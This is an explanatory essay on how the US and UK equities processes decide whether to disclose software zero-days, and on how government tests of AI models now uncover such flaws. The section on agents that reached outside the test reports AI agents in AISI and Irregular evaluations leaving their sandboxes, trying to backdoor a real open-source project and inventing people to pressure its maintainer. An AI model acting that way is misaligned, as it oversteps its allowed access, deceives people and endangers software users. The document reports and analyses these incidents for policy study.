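# Government vulnerability equities processes and the zero-days found in state AI testing

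## What a government decides when it finds an unknown software flaw

An equities process is a government's formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a secret flaw in its product or to keep the flaw for spying, policing or military use. The United States runs one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), under a charter that the White House published on 15 November 2017. Britain runs another through GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, which published an account of it in November 2018. "Equity" is Washington's word for an agency's stake in the outcome. The officials who defend networks have one stake in a flaw, and the officials who break into networks have another. (In British usage an "equity" is the flaw itself.)

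Both governments designed these procedures for flaws that people found a few at a time. Government bodies now test AI models that can find flaws on their own, and it is far from clear that the old procedures cover the flaws these tests find. The invented example below introduces the vocabulary.

### A missing check in a web server

Suppose a free web server program runs several million websites, many of them for banks and hospitals. When a browser requests a page, it sends the server a short message, which the server copies into a fixed-size space in memory. In one rarely used feature, the programmers forgot to check that the message fits. A message that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, including some that determines which instruction the machine runs next. Anyone who writes the right kind of message can therefore make the server run commands of their choosing.

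The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or a system that someone could exploit. The crafted message, or a program that sends it, is an exploit. The vulnerability exists in every copy of the server, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Someone has to build the exploit, which can then be copied, sold or stolen. The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, whether a company such as Microsoft or, as here, a group of volunteers.

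An exploitable flaw like this one is a zero-day as long as neither the vendor nor the public knows about the missing check. Schwartz and Knake (2016), who had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House National Security Council, explain in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* that the name refers to the zero days the developer has had to write a patch. They also point out that all software contains vulnerabilities and that most are harmless, so the debate is about the minority that an attacker could use. Once the vendor learns of the missing check, or someone describes it in public, it becomes a known vulnerability. It stays dangerous until the volunteers have written a patch and each website's operator has installed it, which can take a long time.

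When an independent researcher finds a flaw like this, the usual course is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and holds back the details until a fix is ready. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors deal with each other, sets out the steps in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The researcher reports the missing check to the volunteers, who verify it, acknowledge the report and give a date for the patch. The researcher agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch beforehand. The details stay secret until then because, as CERT/CC observes elsewhere, a public warning without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until a remedy exists.

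An equities process settles whether the government will tell the vendor about a flaw at all, so it comes before coordinated disclosure, which is a way of telling the vendor. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a memo from a Washington think tank, treats the VEP as separate from the coordinated disclosure policies that US agencies have adopted.

### Disclose, retain, or something in between

If the finder works for an intelligence agency, the agency must decide whether to disclose the flaw or retain it. If the agency discloses it, the volunteers write a patch that protects every operator who installs it from this attack, including operators in hostile countries. If the agency retains it, it can use the exploit to read the files of a foreign ministry that runs the same web server, but banks and hospitals at home stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

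Governments did not always face this dilemma. Healey (2016) notes in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that adversaries such as the Soviet Union once used their own communications technology, so American codebreakers could exploit its weaknesses without putting American companies at risk. The internet ended that separation by putting nearly everyone on the same products.

A government that retains a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it soon. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, used the term NOBUS, for "nobody but us", for flaws they thought were so obscure or complex that only the NSA could use them. The bet fails if someone else finds the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, or if someone steals the exploit, in which case the flaw's obscurity is no protection.

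An agency that retains a flaw can still disclose it later, but it cannot undo a disclosure, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the patch repaired. Disclosure rarely ends the flaw's intelligence value overnight, though, since the foreign ministry may be slow to patch too.

Officials also have choices between these two, and under the 2017 US charter they may use several of them:

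- They can share only a mitigation. The government advises operators to switch off the seldom-used feature without explaining why. This protects those who follow the advice, but a clever reader of the advice now knows where to look.
- They can limit the government's own use, for instance to one target or a few months. Schwartz and Knake give the case of a police investigation whose only information comes through lawful interception that depends on the flaw. The police might keep the flaw until the investigation ends, and then disclose it.
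- They can warn allied governments in secret. Allied officials can then protect their own networks, though the banks and hospitals in those countries remain in the dark, and more people hold a secret that could leak.

The NSA did some of this before the charter. In Senate testimony that Healey quotes, Admiral Michael Rogers said in March 2014 that when the NSA withholds a flaw, it tries to find other ways to reduce the risk to US systems.

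### The policy of February 2010

Until 2010, the NSA's director in effect made the final decision in the United States. The agency had developed a careful internal review in the early 2000s, according to Healey, but other departments had no formal part in it.

Schwartz and Knake trace the change to a directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. It ordered several departments to write a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend US systems, and the plan recommended an equities process. A working group under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence drafted the policy, dated 16 February 2010. The public first saw it in 2015, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. That copy is the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology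 and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015).

The drafters acknowledged that the government previously had no common policy. They required agencies to submit any vulnerability that was "both newly discovered and not publicly known". They also created the Equities Review Board (ERB), a group of senior officials from several agencies that decided by majority vote when its members could not agree. The NSA's defensive arm kept the records.

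The policy had wide exemptions. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before it took effect. Flaws found through open, unclassified, federally funded research were also exempt from review and required only a notice to the NSA office that ran the process. A flaw counted as "publicly known" only if published material discussed both the flaw and how to exploit it, and leaked classified information did not qualify. A flaw could therefore be posted on a hacker's website and still not count as publicly known.

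The policy probably had little effect at first. A former National Security Council staff member told Healey that the process lay "dormant" after 2010 while the NSA went on using its own. The review group that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents did not mention the policy in its December 2013 report. The group recommended that the government generally ensure zero-days are patched quickly. In rare cases, the government could briefly use one to collect high-priority intelligence, after senior review by all the departments concerned. Obama accepted the idea in January 2014, in a decision that stayed classified.

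### Heartbleed, 2014

The policy came into the open because of an accusation that the government insists was false. In April 2014 security researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web used. An attacker could use it to steal information that the encryption was supposed to protect. Within days Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed people, reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had regularly used it. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence flatly denied this the same evening, in statements that the national security site Lawfare reproduced. No public document settles whether the report was true.

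The denials were not enough, and the White House had to explain what it would have done with such a flaw. In a statement in the Associated Press's *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014), the National Security Council described a "reinvigorated" process that was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need. On 28 April, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Daniel (2014), went further in *Heartbleed*, listing nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw.

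For the web server, the questions are roughly these. How much do critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems depend on the server? Is the risk significant if nobody patches the flaw? How much harm could a hostile state or a criminal group do with it, and would the government notice if one were already exploiting it? How badly does the agency need the intelligence, and could it get that intelligence another way? Could the agency use the flaw briefly and then disclose it? How likely is somebody else to find it? Can anyone patch it or reduce the danger?

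For a flaw in server software that runs several million websites, the answers to Daniel's questions lean heavily toward disclosure. But he attached no weights to the questions and wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", so two honest officials could go through the list and disagree. He also moved the decision to a review board at the National Security Council, which he now chaired. According to Healey, the NSA no longer decided alone.

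It is uncertain how many flaws the government kept under this arrangement. The NSA stated in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That figure excludes foreign products not used there, and the NSA gave no total. Healey's team at Columbia University, working largely from interviews, estimated that the government kept fewer than ten a year and held dozens in total. Estimates about a secret programme deserve some caution, but these suggest the scale officials had designed the process to handle.

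### EternalBlue and WannaCry, 2017

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. The first batch contained fifteen exploits, several for zero-days in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. The tools dated from 2013, before the White House took charge of the process. Healey concluded that the NSA should have told the companies, and that its silence had probably violated the intent of Obama's policy, though not its letter.

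On 14 April 2017 the group published a set of tools for attacking Microsoft Windows. One was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The flaw resembled the missing check in the invented web server. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice for the update that fixed it, an attacker could run code on a machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Microsoft had issued the update on 14 March, a month before the leak, and on 15 April Fortune (2017) called the leak a "dud".

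That judgement lasted four weeks, until Friday 12 May, when ransomware called WannaCry spread around the world, locking computers' files and demanding payment. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), its makers had drawn on the exploits stolen from the NSA. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. The ransomware locked devices at 34 of those trusts, and the other 46 had trouble for other reasons, such as shutting down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The damage might have been worse if a researcher had not found and triggered a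 "kill switch" in the program that evening.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, Fortune reported. The comparison is fair for the exploit, which the NSA built and failed to protect, but less so for the flaw, which was no longer a zero-day because Microsoft had patched it 59 days before the attack. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the update on them. WannaCry is evidence against retaining flaws, because a secret exploit got out, but it also shows that disclosure does little for people who do not patch.

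Six months later, the White House published the unclassified part of the VEP charter, including the membership of the review board. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to worry about hacking tools that the government had lost. In a statement that Sauter (2017) reprinted in *Document*, the White House coordinator similarly said that "recent cybersecurity incidents of global impact" had increased interest in a process that could withstand public scrutiny. The coordinator also described reform as a priority since taking the post, so WannaCry may have sped up the charter's release rather than caused it. The coordinator rejected both disclosing every flaw and withholding every flaw, and debate over how much retention is justified has continued since.

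### When the finder is an AI model

Until now, people have found the flaws in this history, and usually their job was to look for flaws to report or use. AI is changing that quickly. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey, the historian of the process, and Daniel, who once ran it, argue that a coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the US process.

In the web server example, a government body tests how well a new AI model can hack by giving it a copy of the server. A few hours later, the model returns a working exploit for the missing check, which no one had noticed. The staff only meant to grade the model, but they now hold a zero-day in software that several million websites depend on. They could tell the server's volunteers that afternoon, pass the flaw to an intelligence agency, submit it to the equities process, or leave it in a folder of test results, which raises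 the question of who decides what they do.

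## How government tests of AI models turn up real flaws

What the staff in the web server example do with the flaw will depend partly on which government body employs them. An intelligence agency, unlike a standards agency, may have several uses for a secret flaw. It also matters how they found the flaw. Most tests of AI models are meant only to measure the models, and some kinds are very unlikely to turn up a zero-day.

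### The bodies that test models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian tester of AI models in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI evaluated its hacking ability, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. NIST depends on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

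The NSA is in a more awkward position because it is part of the Defense Department and might want to keep secret any flaw its testers find. The NSA has an AI Security Center, and in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 President Trump told it, along with the heads of defense, energy and intelligence, to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service expects this could include joint testing.

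In Britain, AI models are tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is separate from GCHQ, which runs the UK Equities Process, but works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. AISI runs two kinds of hacking test. The first consists of narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, that each test a specific skill. The second uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

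Government testers often see more of a model's ability than its customers do. Developers usually release a model with filters that block dangerous requests, but let trusted testers switch them off to find out the most the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A government tester may therefore find a flaw that an ordinary customer of the same model would struggle to find, at least for a while. That should make early rediscovery somewhat less likely, except by attackers who use models without such filters.

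### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which makes US testing of models' hacking ability formal and largely secret. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks). They must consult Commerce through the director of NIST, so NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is consulted on the scheme but does not run it.

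Their main job is to create a classified benchmarking process, which measures how good a model is at hacking and sets the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. The order does not define "covered frontier model" further, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

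The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer for the model.

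Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence for new models. The government has sometimes been more forceful than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the voluntary scheme with the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking capabilities.

Early access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. They seem meant to protect the developer, whose unreleased model would be valuable to a thief or a competitor, but they might also affect what happens to a flaw. Suppose an NSA tester gives a borrowed model the web server, and the model returns an exploit for the missing check. The volunteers who maintain the server have no part in the agreement, yet the tester learned of their flaw through access that the agreement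 governs. Whether nondisclosure terms could keep such a flaw out of the VEP is a legal question, and Section 3 has no provision for it. It does not mention the VEP at all, or tell testers what to do with a flaw that turns up during benchmarking. (Section 2 creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is a separate scheme.)

The framework may address this point, but outsiders may never find out. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, from August 2026, cites media reports that the administration does not plan to make the framework public. The NSA also appears to have published nothing about flaws found in its own tests of models. Because the benchmarking is classified, outsiders cannot tell from this silence whether the agency found no flaws, disclosed every one or retained some.

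### Benchmarks made from known flaws

The simplest way to test a model's hacking ability is to give it a well-understood flaw and see what it can do with it. CAISI and AISI did this together in July 2026 with Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model at the time. CAISI (2026) published their account a week after the model's release. It relies largely on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University made up of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

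For each vulnerability, the model tries to progress through a series of stages. With the web server, it would first have to make the server run the faulty code, then make it crash. It would then have to read and overwrite memory at will, and after that control which instruction runs next. At the final stage, it could run any code.

GLM-5.2, previously the strongest at hacking among models with downloadable weights, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, but it did not reach the highest level for any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models reached that level for an average of 20.

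CAISI reports no new flaw from this test, which is unsurprising because the testers started from vulnerabilities that were already public. The governments learned nothing about V8 that its makers did not know, so they had nothing to put through an equities process. But the testers did obtain working attack code, some of it written by stronger American models tested for comparison. As WannaCry showed, such code can still do harm after a patch is released, so the testers need to guard it.

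The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven out of ten. This test was unlikely to reveal a zero-day either, because AISI's designers had deliberately built in the weaknesses that the attack uses.

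### Real software as the target

Planted and well-known flaws make scoring easy, but they are a poor guide to how a model would do against software that people use today. To measure that, testers have to run the model on real code, where it may find a flaw that nobody planted.

Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking ability in partnership with major AI developers, built a system for studying how models behave in adversarial settings. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, after the company began adding codebases that resembled software in everyday use, the system flagged three flaws that turned out to be zero-days. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code repositories, and one was in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript.

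The flaws were of ordinary kinds. One in Soft Serve let an outsider insert control characters into text, which a terminal may treat as commands. The other, in the automatic messages Soft Serve sends to other servers, could let someone make it contact addresses it should not. QuickJS kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. Irregular reported all three flaws to the maintainers and worked with them on fixes, and the flaws were publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-64494, CVE-2025-64522 and CVE-2025-63998.

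This is the closest documented match to the web server example, since the testers set out to grade models and found zero-days in other people's products. But Irregular is a private company and was free to report what it found. CAISI, the NSA and AISI do not appear to have published a similar case. They may seldom test on current software, or they may have found flaws and told the vendors privately.

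Government testers could also have found zero-days without noticing. When Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system in May 2025, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 1 to 50, according to Irregular. Someone has to go through the false alarms to find the real flaw. A testing body that only wants a score may not do this, so a zero-day could sit unrecognised in its test records.

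Models have become much more reliable since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100 percent on the company's individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, though it did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. As models improve, fewer false alarms hide their genuine finds, which makes it harder for a testing body to claim that it had not noticed them.

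### A simulated network with no planted way in

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, falls between a planted exercise and a test on real software, because the institute built the network but did not build a way to break in. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, that it began making harder ranges after April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, working with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

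OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

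Constantin also reports that, beyond applying existing tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Human researchers find zero-days in much the same way. The result calls for some caution, though, because AISI had switched off the safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

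AISI writes that the models identified attack paths that "we did not intentionally place". Whether these paths matter to an equities process depends on what they ran through. Some may have come from a careless setting in AISI's own network, which its engineers can correct. But if a path ran through an unknown flaw in a commercial product that AISI had installed, AISI would be holding a zero-day.

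A hardened network with no planted route can fall without zero-days, because networks often fall to ordinary mistakes in how sound products are connected. The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), leaves open whether zero-days were used. In two sentences, it describes the range as a test of whether a model can discover and exploit a path by itself, and notes that the safeguards were off.

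Tests like this are now quick enough to repeat many times. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, a 30-day window like the one in the US order would fit more than 40 consecutive runs, and testers can run several at once. Because each run may take a different route, a testing body that wants to know whether it has found a vendor's flaw would have to read the record of every run, each of which covers many hours of a model's work.

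### Scans of the government's own systems

Some government teams use models to look for flaws on purpose. In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, ran weekly hackathons in which staff pointed AI models at the government's own public code. AISI and NCSC specialists worked closely with the teams. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine government organisations in a month, for £13,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Each finding cost about £32, not counting the time of the people who checked them.

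Each team built its own tools. One passed every code repository through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work, and then a person checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanning programs first and had models investigate what they flagged, partly by combining small weaknesses into larger attacks. A third department turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for the model.

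The most serious findings would have let outsiders get past a login, see private data or run their own code. In one case, a specially written comment from a stranger on a public code repository behind an important digital service could run code on the machine that handled the repository's automated tasks. The Centre reports that teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

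The Government Cyber Coordination Centre said that some of the findings from the UK government's AI hackathons were "previously unknown" and that others were already understood and under control. Some press coverage gave the impression that the hackathons had found many zero-days, and *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) called some of the findings zero days. The centre also counted findings, and a finding is not always a vulnerability that an attacker could use. In one case, an agent downgraded its own finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place.

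More importantly, the government wrote this code, so for most purposes it was the vendor. A team that finds a flaw discloses it by telling the colleagues who maintain the service, and has little to gain from keeping it secret. The Centre does not report any flaws in outside vendors' products. The malicious comment case involved a tool from the code-hosting company GitHub, but the flaw came from how a government repository used it.

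This may soon change, because the Centre plans a second phase that will extend the scans from public code to "closed-source estates". If those include software that departments have bought, the scans could find zero-days in products that companies and other governments also use. Staff would then have to decide whom to tell, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, would already be involved.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which AISI staff used several models to attack a copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The copy held no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that researchers should not see.

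The quality of the results depended heavily on the method. Asking a model only to read the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems, but an experienced engineer found many of them less serious than the model had claimed, or not exploitable. Having an agent test the running system, or a security researcher steer the model, gave more reliable results. Both methods found a weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The attack took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, though a more advanced one flagged some of the activity.

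Here too the flaw was in AISI's own setup, and AISI fixed it. It reports no flaw in Amazon's products. The models found "supply-chain security weaknesses", a phrase that usually refers to the outside components a system depends on, but AISI does not say whether any were in the components themselves or only in how it used them.

### Agents that reached outside the test

Unlike in the cases so far, the models in a test that AISI ran in late July 2026 did not all stay within the systems their testers had chosen. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and, as usual, had switched off the developers' filters.

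On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and found that an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had also invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and later counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but conceded that several cases had come close to causing it.

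AISI thinks the agents were trying to finish their assigned task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

AISI's published account of the main incidents does not describe a zero-day. In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to plant a backdoor in a public software project, which would have created a new vulnerability rather than exposed an existing one. An equities process has no category for this, and there was little to weigh, because nobody would want to keep such a backdoor. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI also contacted others affected and planned an outside review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It has since decided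 that testers must justify internet access each time, and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

The same thing happened to other testers that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. CyberScoop describes a case at Irregular on 29 July, when a faulty setup let OpenAI's models onto the public internet, where they broke into a real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

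If an agent gets in with an exposed password, testers usually need to tell only the organisation that exposed it. If it got in through a flaw in a product, they would also need to tell the vendor, whose other customers would still be at risk. Martin writes that basic means explain most of the break-ins, but does not explain the rest. In the incidents that OpenAI disclosed, GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to use a server holding code meant to exploit a software vulnerability. The setup did not work, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the code had reached a real target. CyberScoop did not report which vulnerability it was or whether the vendor already knew about it.

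## How the US process decides once a flaw has been submitted

Suppose the testers who now hold the web server flaw work for CAISI, and its parent department, Commerce, submits the flaw to the VEP. (Whether Commerce has to do so depends on the charter's entry rules and exceptions.) The steps that follow come from the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which replaced the policy of February 2010.

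### The board, the director and the secretariat

The Equities Review Board (ERB) makes the decisions. Ten departments and agencies each send a senior official who can speak for the head of the agency: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Commerce and the CIA. Other agencies can join the discussion of a particular flaw if they show a stake in it. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a matter is urgent.

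Several of the ten members both protect networks and break into them. Justice includes the FBI, which investigates hackers and sometimes hacks suspects. Homeland Security helps companies defend themselves, but it also includes the Secret Service, which has its own criminal cases. Defense includes Cyber Command and the NSA, which both spies and secures government systems. A department may therefore have to settle an internal disagreement before its representative can take a position, and it is hard to predict from the list of members how a vote on the web server flaw would go. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is also a member, so it would help decide what happens to a flaw that CAISI found.

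The director of the VEP is an official on the National Security Council staff. The charter gives the job to the president's special assistant and cybersecurity coordinator "or equivalent successor", who must make sure that the agencies carry out the policy. The NSA, under the authority of the Secretary of Defense, is the Executive Secretariat. It receives submissions, notifies the other agencies, arranges discussions and keeps the records. The NSA often has a large stake in the decisions, and critics want to change this arrangement.

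### From submission to decision

Commerce first sends the NSA a description of the missing check, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to either disclose the flaw or "restrict" it, the charter's word for retaining it. CAISI only wanted to grade a model and has no use for the exploit, so Commerce recommends disclosure.

If the submission arrives on a Monday, the NSA has one business day, until Tuesday, to notify the contacts at all the participating agencies. The agencies then have five business days, until the following Tuesday, to claim an equity and to accept or oppose Commerce's recommendation. Energy might claim one because electricity companies run the server, and agree that the volunteers should be told about the flaw. The CIA might claim one because a foreign ministry also runs it, and oppose telling them.

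Because of the objection, Commerce, the CIA and the NSA have to hold talks within seven business days, by Thursday of the third week. Otherwise the agencies would have agreed within about a week. The participants are meant to be experts on the flaw and its uses, and they may reach a compromise, such as letting the CIA use the flaw against the one ministry for three months before Commerce discloses it. If they can't agree, they draw up options for the board.

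The board also tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the members vote on a preliminary determination, which becomes final unless an agency with an equity contests it. A contested case goes to increasingly senior committees of the National Security Council and can in principle reach the president.

The charter sets precise deadlines for the early steps but none for the board's decision or for an appeal, beyond a general expectation that officials will act quickly. A disputed flaw could spend two and a half weeks in the early steps and then nearly a month waiting for the next meeting, unless the director calls one sooner, and the banks and hospitals would remain exposed throughout.

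If the government decides to disclose a flaw, it should do so within seven business days where possible. The agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor, because it is assumed to understand the flaw best, but it can hand the job to another agency. Commerce would send the volunteers the details, give the NSA a copy for its records, and check later whether the volunteers had dealt with the flaw. If they ignored the report or acted too slowly given the danger, Commerce would notify the NSA, and the government could take other steps, such as advising operators to switch off the faulty feature.

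If the government retains a flaw, the board must reassess it every year until the government discloses it, the flaw becomes public, or something else removes the danger. According to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the security newsletter Zero Day, an agency that learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting a retained flaw must notify the secretariat. Board members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

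A retained flaw could go through the yearly review many times. The newsletter Zero Day cites 2017 research by RAND, a policy research organisation, on flaws that a private seller had made available to the US government. These flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the vendor accidentally removed them in a new version. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who has advised the government, told Zero Day that each renewal means the board must have concluded that the risk had not grown enough for the government to stop using the flaw.

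### Working through Annex B

Annex B of the charter lists questions for board members to consider, in four groups: defense; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and international partnerships. The list is a longer, more systematic version of the nine questions that Obama's cybersecurity coordinator published after Heartbleed.

The defensive group is by far the longest. It covers the threat, the vulnerability itself, the likely impact and the ways to reduce the damage. Some of the answers are easy for the web server. Several million websites run it, and their users rely heavily on its security. An attacker needs no password or inside access, only the ability to send a message, and the missing check is enough by itself to take over the machine. (Many flaws are useful only in combination with others, which would count in favour of less urgency.)

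The likelihood that somebody else will find the flaw is much harder to judge. CAISI's model found it in a few hours, which suggests that anyone with an equally good model could do the same. But if the developer has not yet released the model, few people have one. The board might reasonably judge rediscovery unlikely when it votes, but that could change within a month if the model is released. A yearly reassessment might not catch the change for months, although the board can reconsider the flaw sooner.

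Some defensive considerations can favour retention. Members have to consider whether attackers will work out the flaw from the patch, and whether enough people will install the patch to make up for that. Slow patching is a serious concern, since WannaCry mostly hit computers that had not installed an available patch. If most small websites never update their server software, a patch protects the operators who install it but helps attackers reach the rest. I don't expect this to decide the web server case, because operators who don't update are also exposed if someone else finds the flaw, but it could matter for old industrial equipment that nobody can easily update.

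For the remaining defensive questions, members consider whether operators can protect themselves without a patch, as they can here, and whether defenders could detect an attack. They also estimate how likely the volunteers are to write a good patch, how soon operators will install it, and what share of machines will still lack it after a year.

The CIA makes its case under the operational group of questions. It can easily show that the flaw would be useful for collecting intelligence, but Annex B separates demonstrated value from potential value, and a flaw that a model found last week has only potential value. The CIA would do better on the questions about targets, which include whether the flaw offers special value against hackers, high-priority intelligence targets or military targets, or helps protect soldiers or civilians. It would also have to explain why it couldn't get into the ministry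 some other way.

The last operational question is whether disclosure would reveal intelligence sources or methods. That risk could decide the outcome for a flaw that a spy supplied. It should matter little for the web server, because a report to the volunteers can describe the missing check without mentioning the test, even if the test is classified.

The commercial and international groups contain one question each, and the wording is nearly identical: if people learned that the government had known about the flaw, how would that affect its relations with industry, or with other countries? The drafters presumably had in mind reactions like Microsoft's anger after WannaCry. Under these two questions, harm to a hospital in an allied country counts only through the ally's reaction to the news.

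Annex B contains no weights, scores or thresholds. Board members could all agree that a criminal group has a one-in-ten chance of finding the missing check within a year, and that the ministry's files would help American diplomats in a coming negotiation, yet still disagree about whether the files are worth the risk. Nothing in Annex B would show which of them was wrong. The drafters called for repeatable methods for comparing risks and benefits objectively, but the public charter does not contain one.

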